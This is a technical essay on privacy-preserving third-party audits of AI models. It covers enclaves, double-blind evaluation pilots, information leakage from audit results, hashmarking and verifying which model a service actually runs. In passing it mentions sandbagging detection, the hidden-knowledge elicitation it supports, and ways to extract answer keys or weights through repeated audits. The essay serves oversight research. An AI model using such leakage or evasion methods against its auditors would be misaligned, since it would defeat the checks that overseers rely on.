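PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. For the manual, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The auditor prepares the 200 questions, the answer key and the grading code.
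2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both request a signed report from the enclave and check it.
4. The developer can supply a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one but contains nothing secret. The auditor uses it to write and debug its code, and can supply mock questions about an invented pump in return. The parties can skip this step if they use a standard interface.
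5. Each party uploads its files and code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reads the visible part of the other's code, sees the enclave's confirmation about the redacted parts, and approves or rejects the test.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose in advance.

If the grading happens inside the enclave, nobody has to see a correct answer about the manual. The result could be a single number, such as $K$, although the parties still have to consider how much someone could learn from it.

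Joint approval also lets the developer check that the auditor is staying within agreed limits by reviewing the code instead of reading every query. But the developer can't tell whether the hidden questions are about the manual, so it would have to rely on limits in the code, such as a maximum number of queries and a fixed format for the result.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried the procedure without using secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and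 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the files to transfer, the test to run and the results to come back. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say only that the run took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave.

In this trial, Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset, and the researcher running the test could see the model's whole architecture. The trial therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out together, but it couldn't show that either would trust the system with real secrets.

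*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a public record. After the test, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data to the result, and publishes it in a log. A regulator could later confirm that a score came from a particular model and test without seeing either.

Their prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. To save memory, they rounded the weights to 4 bits each. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic requests, and repeated the test on ordinary machines.

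| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of cores outside it, but the price roughly doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as running on a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The researchers expect that a GPU enclave could reduce the overhead to about five times.

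The lower accuracy is a bigger concern for the manual. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the GPU and the other machines to the rounding and to a difference in context size. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 4 bits reduced how much a model could store, so a rounded copy might get the pump's pressure wrong even if the original had it right. In the Attestable Audits protocol, an enclave can do the rounding and sign a statement proving that the copy came from the original, but not that it knows the same facts.

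The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model that the partners call "frontier-class", although it is the light version of a model family from 2025. There were two evaluations:

- AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
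- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The enclave ran in Google's cloud, on a machine with one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its own staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

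The pilot shows that a leading developer and two outside testers were willing to put material they wanted to protect into the same enclave. Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so readers can't judge the model's safety from the pilot. Their figure for the computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from the pilot.

Trask and colleagues also admit several gaps. The testers could not inspect all of Gemini's code or restrict it to the list of permitted operations, because rewriting the software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew and accepted this. The operating system's source code is public and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because the process uses private signing keys. They therefore can't independently confirm that the hash in the attestation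 report comes from a build of the source code they have read. Google's own services also signed and verified that report.

Google therefore owned the model, operated the machine and was part of the system used to verify it. If a tester worried that prompts might accidentally end up in training data, the pilot still offered more protection than a promise not to log them. It offered less protection to a tester who suspected Google of trying to read the prompts, because some of the evidence would come from Google.

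Intel could take over part of Google's role. NCC Group (2025), a security firm Google hired to review the platform, describes a connection to Intel's separate service for verifying attestations. Using that service could reduce reliance on Google's verifier, but Intel would then be checking reports from its own chips. Making the operating system reproducible and removing the uninspected code would take more work.

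Trask and colleagues say that when both sides keep secrets, legal agreements and code review now delay testing more than computing costs do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a broader gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

### Measuring activations inside the enclave

The 2026 pilot covered only prompts and responses. A test of the manual with the same limit could miss facts that the model stores but doesn't produce. Gekhman and colleagues found such facts in other models. To look for them without exposing the questions, the auditor would have to measure activations inside the enclave. The hardware disables ordinary debugging tools attached from outside, so the measuring code has to be part of the software that both sides approve.

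*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "glass-box" design for testing a model when both sides keep secrets, similar to the "de facto" white-box access that Tlaie and Farrell described in 2025. An enclave holds the model, a fixed interface returns selected measurements without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the measuring interface. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, each dividing trust differently, to encourage more developers to take part.

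McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list the operations in a version of this design from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels:

| Operation | What it does | Possible use for the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Records the model's internal vectors | Compute the internal $K$ with a probe |
| Steering | Changes activations while the model runs | Test whether weakening a tendency to refuse brings out answers |
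| Expert-routing analysis | Shows which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token | Compare how the model processes real and invented part names |
| Input gradients | Measure how small changes to the input would affect the output | See which words in a question the answer depends on |

A fixed list is easier for a developer to review than arbitrary code, but it limits the auditor, because any new kind of measurement would need another round of development and approval. The list also omits further training, which was the most effective way to expose hidden ability in the sandbagging game led by the AI Security Institute.

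Pour Demain has tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in an enclave. In its technical brief, McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, report a slowdown of 33% to 38%. They give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% figure seems to be for a second model that they don't name.

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a November event in Brussels, gives a much lower figure of 5% to 7% for a model of the same size. The two figures are compatible because the lower one is for ordinary use of the model in an enclave, which slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%, while the higher one is for use with the measuring tool switched on.

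The difference comes from how the processor and the GPU communicate. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate GPU operations. Normally, the software records the sequence once and then replays it with one instruction per token. The measuring tool, vLLM-Lens, copies activations with Python code that runs as each layer finishes, and a replayed recording skips that code. The tool therefore turns off the recording, so the processor has to send every operation separately, and in an enclave each one crosses an encrypted link.

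McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two effects with timings that appear to come from the second model:

| Setup | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded operations, no measuring tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate operations, no measuring tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate operations, with measuring tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

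Most of the slowdown comes from sending operations separately, which is slow even without the tool. The percentages leave out a larger slowdown. Measuring activations in the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times the 0.445 seconds needed to run the model normally outside it, mainly because running without the recording is slow both inside and outside the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording for layers that the auditor isn't measuring.

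For the manual, even a fivefold slowdown would probably be acceptable, because the auditor has only about 1,000 pairs of questions and candidate answers to process. *vLLM-Lens* reports a full evaluation of the 745-billion-parameter GLM 5 in under six minutes, though this was outside an enclave. The tool reads only the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. That is enough for a simple probe, but expert-routing analysis would need extra code.

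Further training in an enclave is also feasible. Verma and Drean trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as the one in the example, on eight GPUs. The enclave reduced training speed by 21% when they trained all the weights and by 30% for only an adapter. Adapter training slowed more because each step involves less calculation, so communication takes up a larger share of the time. With the developer's approval, the auditor could therefore put some of its questions in a training file without letting the developer read them.

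The slowdown depends heavily on the software. In Verma and Drean's tests of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the delay between tokens grew by about 1% with software adapted to enclaves, but more than doubled with unadapted software when the model was serving few requests at once. The pilot's figure of less than 5% is therefore plausible for some setups but not a safe assumption for all.

### What both sides still have to trust

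An auditor who uses an enclave no longer has to trust the developer with the questions, but both sides have to trust the companies that make the chips. If the secret numbers leaked from a chip, or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, the signatures would be unreliable. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation can't rule out flaws or backdoors. Some manufacturers publish their firmware or pay for outside audits, but according to the paper, the commercial return on this is unclear.

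Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can decide later which attestation to trust. That makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because every enclave receives a copy of them and a single faulty enclave can leak them. This may be a bad trade for the auditor of the manual, who cares about secrecy as well as the result. Rival states may not agree on any chip maker. For them, Cankaya proposes a system that needs no mutually trusted chips and leaves the critical checks to small, simple devices.

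Someone with physical access to the hardware may also be able to tamper with the memory or its connections. Others may infer secrets through side channels, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program uses. Splitting text into tokens can leak information this way, because the program looks up different entries for different words. Programmers can make the lookups follow the same pattern for every input, but this slows the program somewhat.

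A slow leak of this kind threatens the auditor more than the developer, because the auditor's 200 questions, at 100 characters each, take up only 20 kilobytes, while the developer's weights take up 140 gigabytes. The auditor should therefore prefer a machine that the developer doesn't host, since the host is in the best position to observe the machine. When researchers find a flaw, the auditor can refuse to use any chip without the latest update, but an update can't make leaked questions secret again.

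A secure chip also doesn't guarantee a secure service. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, discusses a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. The sample is very small, and a leak at a provider doesn't necessarily mean someone broke into an enclave, but it gives auditors a reason to check the whole path their questions take. Miller also describes public logs of attestations, which let outsiders check later what a service was running on a given day.

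In a 2025 paper, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, points to enclaves' vulnerabilities and lack of security certification, but still considers them a useful extra layer of defence. Even an imperfect enclave makes an auditor's questions harder to read if the auditor would otherwise send them through the developer's ordinary interface. But the enclave adds a risk for an auditor that would otherwise keep its questions to itself.

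A large model may also be too big for one GPU. The model in the example takes up 140 gigabytes, and the Gemini pilot used a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Rounding the weights to one byte each would reduce the model to 70 gigabytes but leave little room for the computation. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that enclaves didn't support several GPUs at once. By mid-2026, Verma and Drean were testing machines with eight GPUs.

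But these machines don't all offer the same protection. Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, isolate a group of GPUs from other users but don't encrypt the links between them, while its Blackwell chips also encrypt the links. Pour Demain's test on eight H200s therefore sent intermediate results between GPUs unencrypted, which could matter if an attacker had physical access to the machine.

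The largest models need several machines. Each machine has to prove what it is running, a process called attestation, and keys and encrypted data have to move safely between machines. IBM Research's *Confidential computing for scaling inference workloads* says that adding machines while keeping attestation correct takes substantial administrative work and slows the system down. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan lists secure connections and memory protection on AI chips among the problems that still need work. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model's design. Trask and colleagues name clusters of machines as their next goal.

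Even with better hardware, the developer could still refuse. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's system had always let the model's owner reject any research question, and suggest that laws could require companies to accept important ones. In the example, the developer could approve the 200 questions but reject activation capture, leaving the auditor with a private test that might miss what the model knows.

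## How much does the audit itself give away?

An enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, but the audit is useless unless some result comes out. Tlaie and Farrell warn that people may be able to work out private details from even a summary. Before the auditor and the developer approve a test, they can list everything that will leave the enclave and calculate the most information that output could carry.

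### Counting the bits

A result with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The model in the example can score anything from 0 to 200, so its total score has 201 possible values and carries at most

$$\log_2 201 \approx 7.7 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation works for other results the enclave might release:

| Released result | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail against a fixed threshold | 1 bit |
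| Total score on 200 questions | 7.7 bits |
| Average $K$, with one true and four false answers per question | 9.6 bits |
| A separate mark for each question | 200 bits |
| One activation vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each | 131,072 bits, or 16 KB |
| One such vector for each of 1,000 inputs | 16 MB |

These are upper limits. If everyone expects the model to guess among five options, they already expect a score near 40, so the exact score adds only about 4.5 bits on average.

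Repeated audits give away more. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes how someone could recover individual marks from totals by changing one answer and running the test again. If the total falls, the earlier answer was right. With 200 extra runs, this method would reveal all 200 marks. More efficient methods might exist, but each total has only 201 possible values, so it provides at most about 7.7 bits. A developer that had logged the questions and their five options would need 2.3 bits to identify each answer, or 464 bits for the whole key. It would therefore need at least 61 totals to be certain of every answer.

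### Why size can mislead

The weights look safe judging by size alone. They contain about 1.1 trillion bits, so copying them through total scores would take about 146 billion audits. Matching the size of the file would take 8.5 million activation vectors, even at 16 KB each.

But an auditor who chooses the inputs can learn a lot from far fewer vectors. Suppose one step in the model multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a square table of weights $W$ to produce $y = Wx$. Each known pair of $x$ and $y$ gives 8,192 equations that the weights must satisfy. With 8,192 independent pairs, the auditor could solve for all 67 million weights in the table. That is only about a thousandth of the model, and rounding and more complicated steps make the rest harder to recover. Still, the loss would be serious if the table contained a valuable design secret. An outsider can learn some design secrets with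 even less access. For example, researchers have worked out a production model's internal width from its output probabilities.

A very small release can also be useful to someone who already has a good guess. If a thief has narrowed the pump's pressure to two values, a single bit is enough to identify the correct one. The developer and auditor therefore need to consider what each recipient already knows as well as how many bits they release.

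Records of the audit can also give away information. Tlaie and Farrell point out that even reports on how often people used certain data may reveal patterns. If the auditor kept returning to one group of questions about the manual, a log of those questions could suggest which equipment mattered most.

### Releasing less

One defence is aggregation, or releasing only the total score instead of a mark for each question. For the 200 questions, this reduces the limit on what the results can reveal from 200 bits to 7.7, but it also hides which parts of the manual the model knows. A score of 60 could come from scattered lucky guesses or from near-complete knowledge of one dangerous chapter. The auditor also can't use the total to find a badly written question.

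A threshold reduces the result to one bit. Suppose the model fails the audit if it scores 50 or more. A model that guesses every answer has about a 5% chance of failing, while a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest has about an 11% chance of passing. The auditor couldn't detect either error from the result, or tell a score of 49 from a score of 30. The two sides also have to fix the threshold beforehand, because an auditor who could choose a new one after each run would need at most eight runs to find the exact score.

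Limiting queries or releases prevents such repetition but can interfere with elicitation, because an auditor may need to try many prompts. One compromise is to let the auditor try 50 prompts inside the enclave and release only the best total, which still carries at most 7.7 bits. The auditor would then need a higher threshold, because the best of 50 independent rounds of guessing would average about 53, compared with 40 for a single round.

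Tlaie and Farrell also suggest limiting bandwidth, and the controlled exit in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* is meant to limit what an evaluator can extract. A limit of 1 MB per audit would make copying the weights impractical, because it would take 140,000 audits. It would do little to protect the auditor's secrets, since the 200 questions and a compressed copy of the manual would together fit in 0.1 MB.

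### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a way to release a total while limiting what anyone can learn about a single mark. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the basic method of calibrating the noise in 2006. Let $M$ be a procedure that adds random noise to a result. It satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

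$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In the example, an entry is the model's mark on one question. Changing that mark can alter the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. One mark can change the total by at most 1, so the usual method is to add noise to the total from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. This distribution peaks sharply at zero, so small errors are the most likely.

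Suppose the true score is 47 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The noise changes the score by at most 6 points 95% of the time, so the published score will usually be between 41 and 53. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model got the pump question right could be at most 62% confident of that after seeing the score, even if they knew the other 199 marks.

| $\varepsilon$ | Size of the noise, 95% of the time | Highest confidence about one mark, starting from 50% |
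|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up to 30 points | 52% |
| 0.5 | Up to 6 points | 62% |
| 1 | Up to 3 points | 73% |
| 2 | Up to 1.5 points | 88% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise makes the score only slightly less precise. A guessing model's score has a standard deviation of 5.7 points from chance alone, and the noise raises this to 6.3. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the standard deviation is about 15, so a model that knew a tenth of the manual would be hard to distinguish from one that knew nothing.

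The protection weakens with every release, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After five releases at 0.5, the total is 2.5 and the highest confidence rises to 92%. After 100 releases of the same score, averaging would remove nearly all the noise. The parties therefore need to agree on a maximum total for $\varepsilon$ and stop releasing scores when they reach it. They also need approved code in the enclave to generate the noise. Otherwise, whoever added it could shift the score in the direction they wanted.

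Related questions also weaken the protection. If ten questions depend on the same pressure reading, whether the model knows that reading could change ten marks at once, and the factor rises from $e^{0.5}$, or 1.6, to $e^5$, or 148. Even with independent questions, differential privacy hides individual marks but leaves the overall level visible by design, so it doesn't help if the secret is that the model knows the manual at all.

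### Publishing a test without its answers

Bricman's proposal, hashmarking, lets people publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers. The questions are readable, but each correct answer appears only as a hash. A model's developer hashes the model's answer in the same way and checks whether the two hashes match.

Experts first write questions and hash their own answers. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the experts return hashed answers or leave a question blank if they are unsure. The auditor discards questions with too few answers or with hashes that don't match, and publishes the rest. The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading a correct answer.

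A cryptographic hash changes completely if one character changes, so "9 bar" and "9.0 bar" would not match, and each question needs one exact answer in an agreed format. The answer also has to be hard to guess, because anyone can hash a list of candidates and look for a match. Mixing in a secret random number, as a commitment does, would prevent this, but it would also prevent developers from checking their models' answers. Hashmarking instead mixes the public question into each hash. This stops attackers from preparing a single table of hashes that works for every question, but they can still try candidates for each question separately.

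Bricman slows this down with a hash function that needs a lot of memory and computing time. With the settings he suggests, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. Trying every whole number from 1 to 500 as the pump's pressure would take just over eight hours. An eight-character part code made of random letters and digits would take about five million years. The hash would give the five-option questions in the example almost no protection, since an attacker could try every option in five minutes.

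A language model can also make guessing faster by putting the most likely answers first. If a model fails on its first attempt but lists the right answer among its top 100, an attacker can find it in at most 100 minutes. Bricman replies that such a model already had some of the knowledge, and suggests measuring knowledge partly by how efficiently a system narrows the search. That definition seems reasonable, but the attacker would still get confirmation of the answer, which the model alone could not have provided.

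Slow hashing also slows down honest testers. Checking one answer to each of the 200 questions takes over three hours on one core. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question when they looked for hidden knowledge, and checking that many different answers to each question would take 139 days on the same core. More processors would shorten the check, but they would speed up an attack equally.

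Hashmarking cannot prevent a developer from lying about its score, because the developer runs the test. Bricman regards it as useful only for developers who want to know what their models can do. He also worries that the public questions could draw attention to dangerous subjects, and suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys. But decoys would make the overall score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions were sensitive, a model could score 90% while getting all of those wrong, or 10% by getting only those right.

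The auditor in the example also wants to keep the questions secret, so they cannot publish a hashmark. Hashed answers could still be useful inside an enclave, since the plain answer key would stay off the machine, provided the questions were open-ended and their answers hard to guess.

### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models on subjects it can't discuss openly. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported that NNSA had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 and would test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot lasting until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Because NNSA worked in its own secure setting,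 it could ask about classified matters without sending the questions to the developer.

Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and did not publish the results of those run by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company did not receive the full evidence about its model.

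The two organisations could share more when they built a classifier to flag worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. As Anthropic described in August 2025, NNSA staff tested Claude models for a year, then wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level the company could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated artificial prompts to test it, which avoided showing NNSA any users' conversations. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

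The disclosure count can include NNSA's replies. A yes or no on each of 300 prompts carries at most 300 bits. If Anthropic expected NNSA to agree with it 95% of the time, the replies would carry only about 86 bits on average. Most of the value would come from the disagreements, since a prompt that looked harmless to Anthropic but not to NNSA would indicate a sensitive subject. NNSA limited this risk by starting from a list it had already judged safe to share.

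In Anthropic's published results, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so if there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. By the $3/n$ rule, no false alarms in 80 tests is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as nearly 4%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and a second system then recognised them as harmless.

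The published numbers describe the filter but don't show what the model knows, and later documents don't either. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear heading, so a reader can't tell from it whether NNSA tested the model.

### When the verdict confirms the secret

Publishing the result of an audit can also show people how far to trust the model's answers. Suppose the public can use the model in the example, and the auditor announces that it answered 180 of 200 open-ended questions correctly. If the questions covered the manual evenly, anyone could ask the model for a setting from the manual and assume that the answer had about a 90% chance of being right, even if none of the questions covered that part of the manual. Publishing only the total doesn't solve the problem, because the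 total is what makes the answers credible. Random noise of up to 6 correct answers either way would only widen the estimate to between 87% and 93%.

US officials have a similar problem when secrets appear in the press. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) forbids staff to do anything that would help an uncleared person locate classified information, or that would confirm that the information is classified or technically accurate. The rule on nuclear information was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 10*, the government's online edition of its energy regulations.

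Denials and silence can also reveal secrets. Training slides from the Department of Energy (2014) warn staff against joking that a published weapon design wouldn't work, since readers would then know to look elsewhere. In another slide's example, an official answers "no" when asked whether there are nuclear weapons in each of two countries, then "no comment" about a third. The department advises giving the same kind of reply to every question on a classified subject.

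An auditor who published clean verdicts for nine models and nothing for the tenth would make the same mistake as that official. To avoid it by treating every model alike, the auditor would have to publish all the verdicts or none. Publishing none would protect the manual, but customers and regulators who rely on public reports would learn nothing. The auditor could instead publish one score covering many subjects, which would reveal less about the manual but would also be weaker evidence for the developer's claim.

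Telling only the developer the result is safer than telling the public, but it still leaks the secret to staff who may not have clearance. They can question the model as often as they like, and a high score would give them reason to believe its answers. An auditor could reduce this risk by giving instructions instead of a verdict, as NNSA did with its list of indicators. For example, a developer can block conversations about a type of pump without knowing whether the model's pressure figure is correct.

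### Verdicts that are hard to contest

If the evidence stays secret, outsiders may not know what an audit found. In June 2026, a US official speaking anonymously said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the public has no way to check whether Mythos broke into the systems or only found weaknesses in them.

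Outside experts can still challenge related claims they can test. According to the Associated Press (2026), more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the government asking it to lift a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely so. Many of them regularly used other models for security work, so they had a basis for comparison, but that experience could not establish what Mythos had done in the classified tests.

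The standards for such tests can also be secret. An executive order from June 2026 created a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models, with a classified threshold. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with any model that meets the threshold before releasing it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. When the White House finalised its voluntary cybersecurity tests in August, an official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

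The Federation proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. This step would take time, and the centres work closely with the agencies whose judgments they would check. But they could examine the evidence without making it public, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

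A similar review could work for the manual, because the auditor committed to the questions and answer key before the test. If the developer disputes a high score, the auditor can open the commitment to a cleared reviewer. The reviewer can confirm that nobody has changed the files, look for errors in the key, and judge whether a competent engineer could have guessed the answers. The developer would see only the reviewer's conclusion, so it would probably want a say in choosing the reviewer.

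## Is the audited model the one in use?

Even if the reviewer agrees with the auditor that the committed weights contain almost nothing from the manual, that finding covers only one 140-gigabyte file. The public uses a service, and the developer can change what runs behind it at any time. The developer could switch to newer weights or to a copy from before unlearning. It could also keep the audited weights but load an adapter, add hidden instructions, turn off a filter, or connect a search tool. The audit would still be correct about the file, but users would have no sign that the service had changed.

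*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a provider might swap in a cheaper model to save money on every request, and that a company with a biased model could show auditors an unbiased one. Others can make the swap without the developer's knowledge. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that substitute another model to cut costs, and attackers who tamper with the output, so developers have their own reasons to want a check. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

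Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, use the term computational integrity for the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. An enclave provides this assurance through attestation to people who trust the chip maker. Without special hardware, someone can rerun the computation, check random parts of it, or verify a proof that covers all of it.

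### Running a sample again

For recomputation, the service logs every input and output, along with its settings and the random numbers that decided each token, and regularly publishes a commitment to the log. The auditor picks entries at random, and a machine that both sides trust runs the committed weights on those inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. The auditor has to choose after the developer commits, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could make only those entries genuine.

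As with a run of clean tests, if a share $q$ of the logged answers came from another model, $n$ checks will find at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1% of answers were swapped and the auditor checked 300, the chance of catching at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{300} = 0.951$, or about 95%. At that rate of swapping, 300 checks work about as well for a log of ten million answers as for one of a hundred thousand. But if the developer swapped only one answer in a log of a million, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of including it. Recomputation is therefore useful for detecting whether the developer routinely serves a different model, but it would probably miss a special version for one customer.

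The sample also can't include conversations that the developer left out of the log. Users could keep signed copies of the replies they receive and check later that the log contains them, or an outside device could record the network traffic.

Even an honest rerun of the same model on the same input may give a different answer, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the total. In a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Subtracting 2,048 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that choosing one different token changes every token after it, so a tiny rounding difference can produce a completely different paragraph.

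A checker can limit this problem by feeding in the recorded answer and testing, at each position, whether the recorded token had one of the highest scores. It can also compare activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a compact hash of the activations with each answer. Unlike an ordinary hash, this one is locality-sensitive, so a checker can use it to recognise activations that are close but not identical.

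Any tolerance for small differences makes the check less sensitive. If half of the swapped answers fell within the tolerance, the chance of catching a 1% swap with 300 checks would drop from 95% to 78%, and the auditor would need about 600 checks to return to 95%. If the tolerance were so tight that one honest answer in 1,000 failed, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing a false alarm. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should therefore measure how often honest reruns fail and look for a failure rate above that, not a single mismatch.

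Recomputation also requires the weights, which the auditor in the example doesn't have. The reruns could be done in an enclave, but both sides would then have to trust its hardware again. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, a referee compares their results at the halfway point to find which half contains the first difference, then repeats this within that half until one step is left. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds, and the referee recomputes only one step. However, honest servers must produce identical results, and the developer would have to give its weights to a second company.

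### Opening random paths

Anchuri and colleagues' main protocol, from March 2026, needs only one server and doesn't rerun anything. It uses a hash tree (or Merkle tree), a commitment that its maker can open one entry at a time.

To build a tree over eight numbers, the owner hashes each number, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Nobody can feasibly change any of the eight numbers and keep the same root. To reveal one number later, the owner sends it with three other hashes, one from each level below the root, and anyone can use these to recompute the root. Revealing one of a million numbers takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a common hash function.

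The protocol applies this to the weights and to the execution trace, the full list of activations from one run:

1. When the developer releases the model, it publishes the root of a tree over the weights.
2. For each question, the service returns an answer and the root of a tree over the trace.
3. The auditor chooses a random path backwards through the model, starting from one number in the output, then moving to one of the numbers that feed into it, and so on to the input.
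4. The service reveals the activations and weights needed to check each number on the path, with the hashes that tie them to the two roots.

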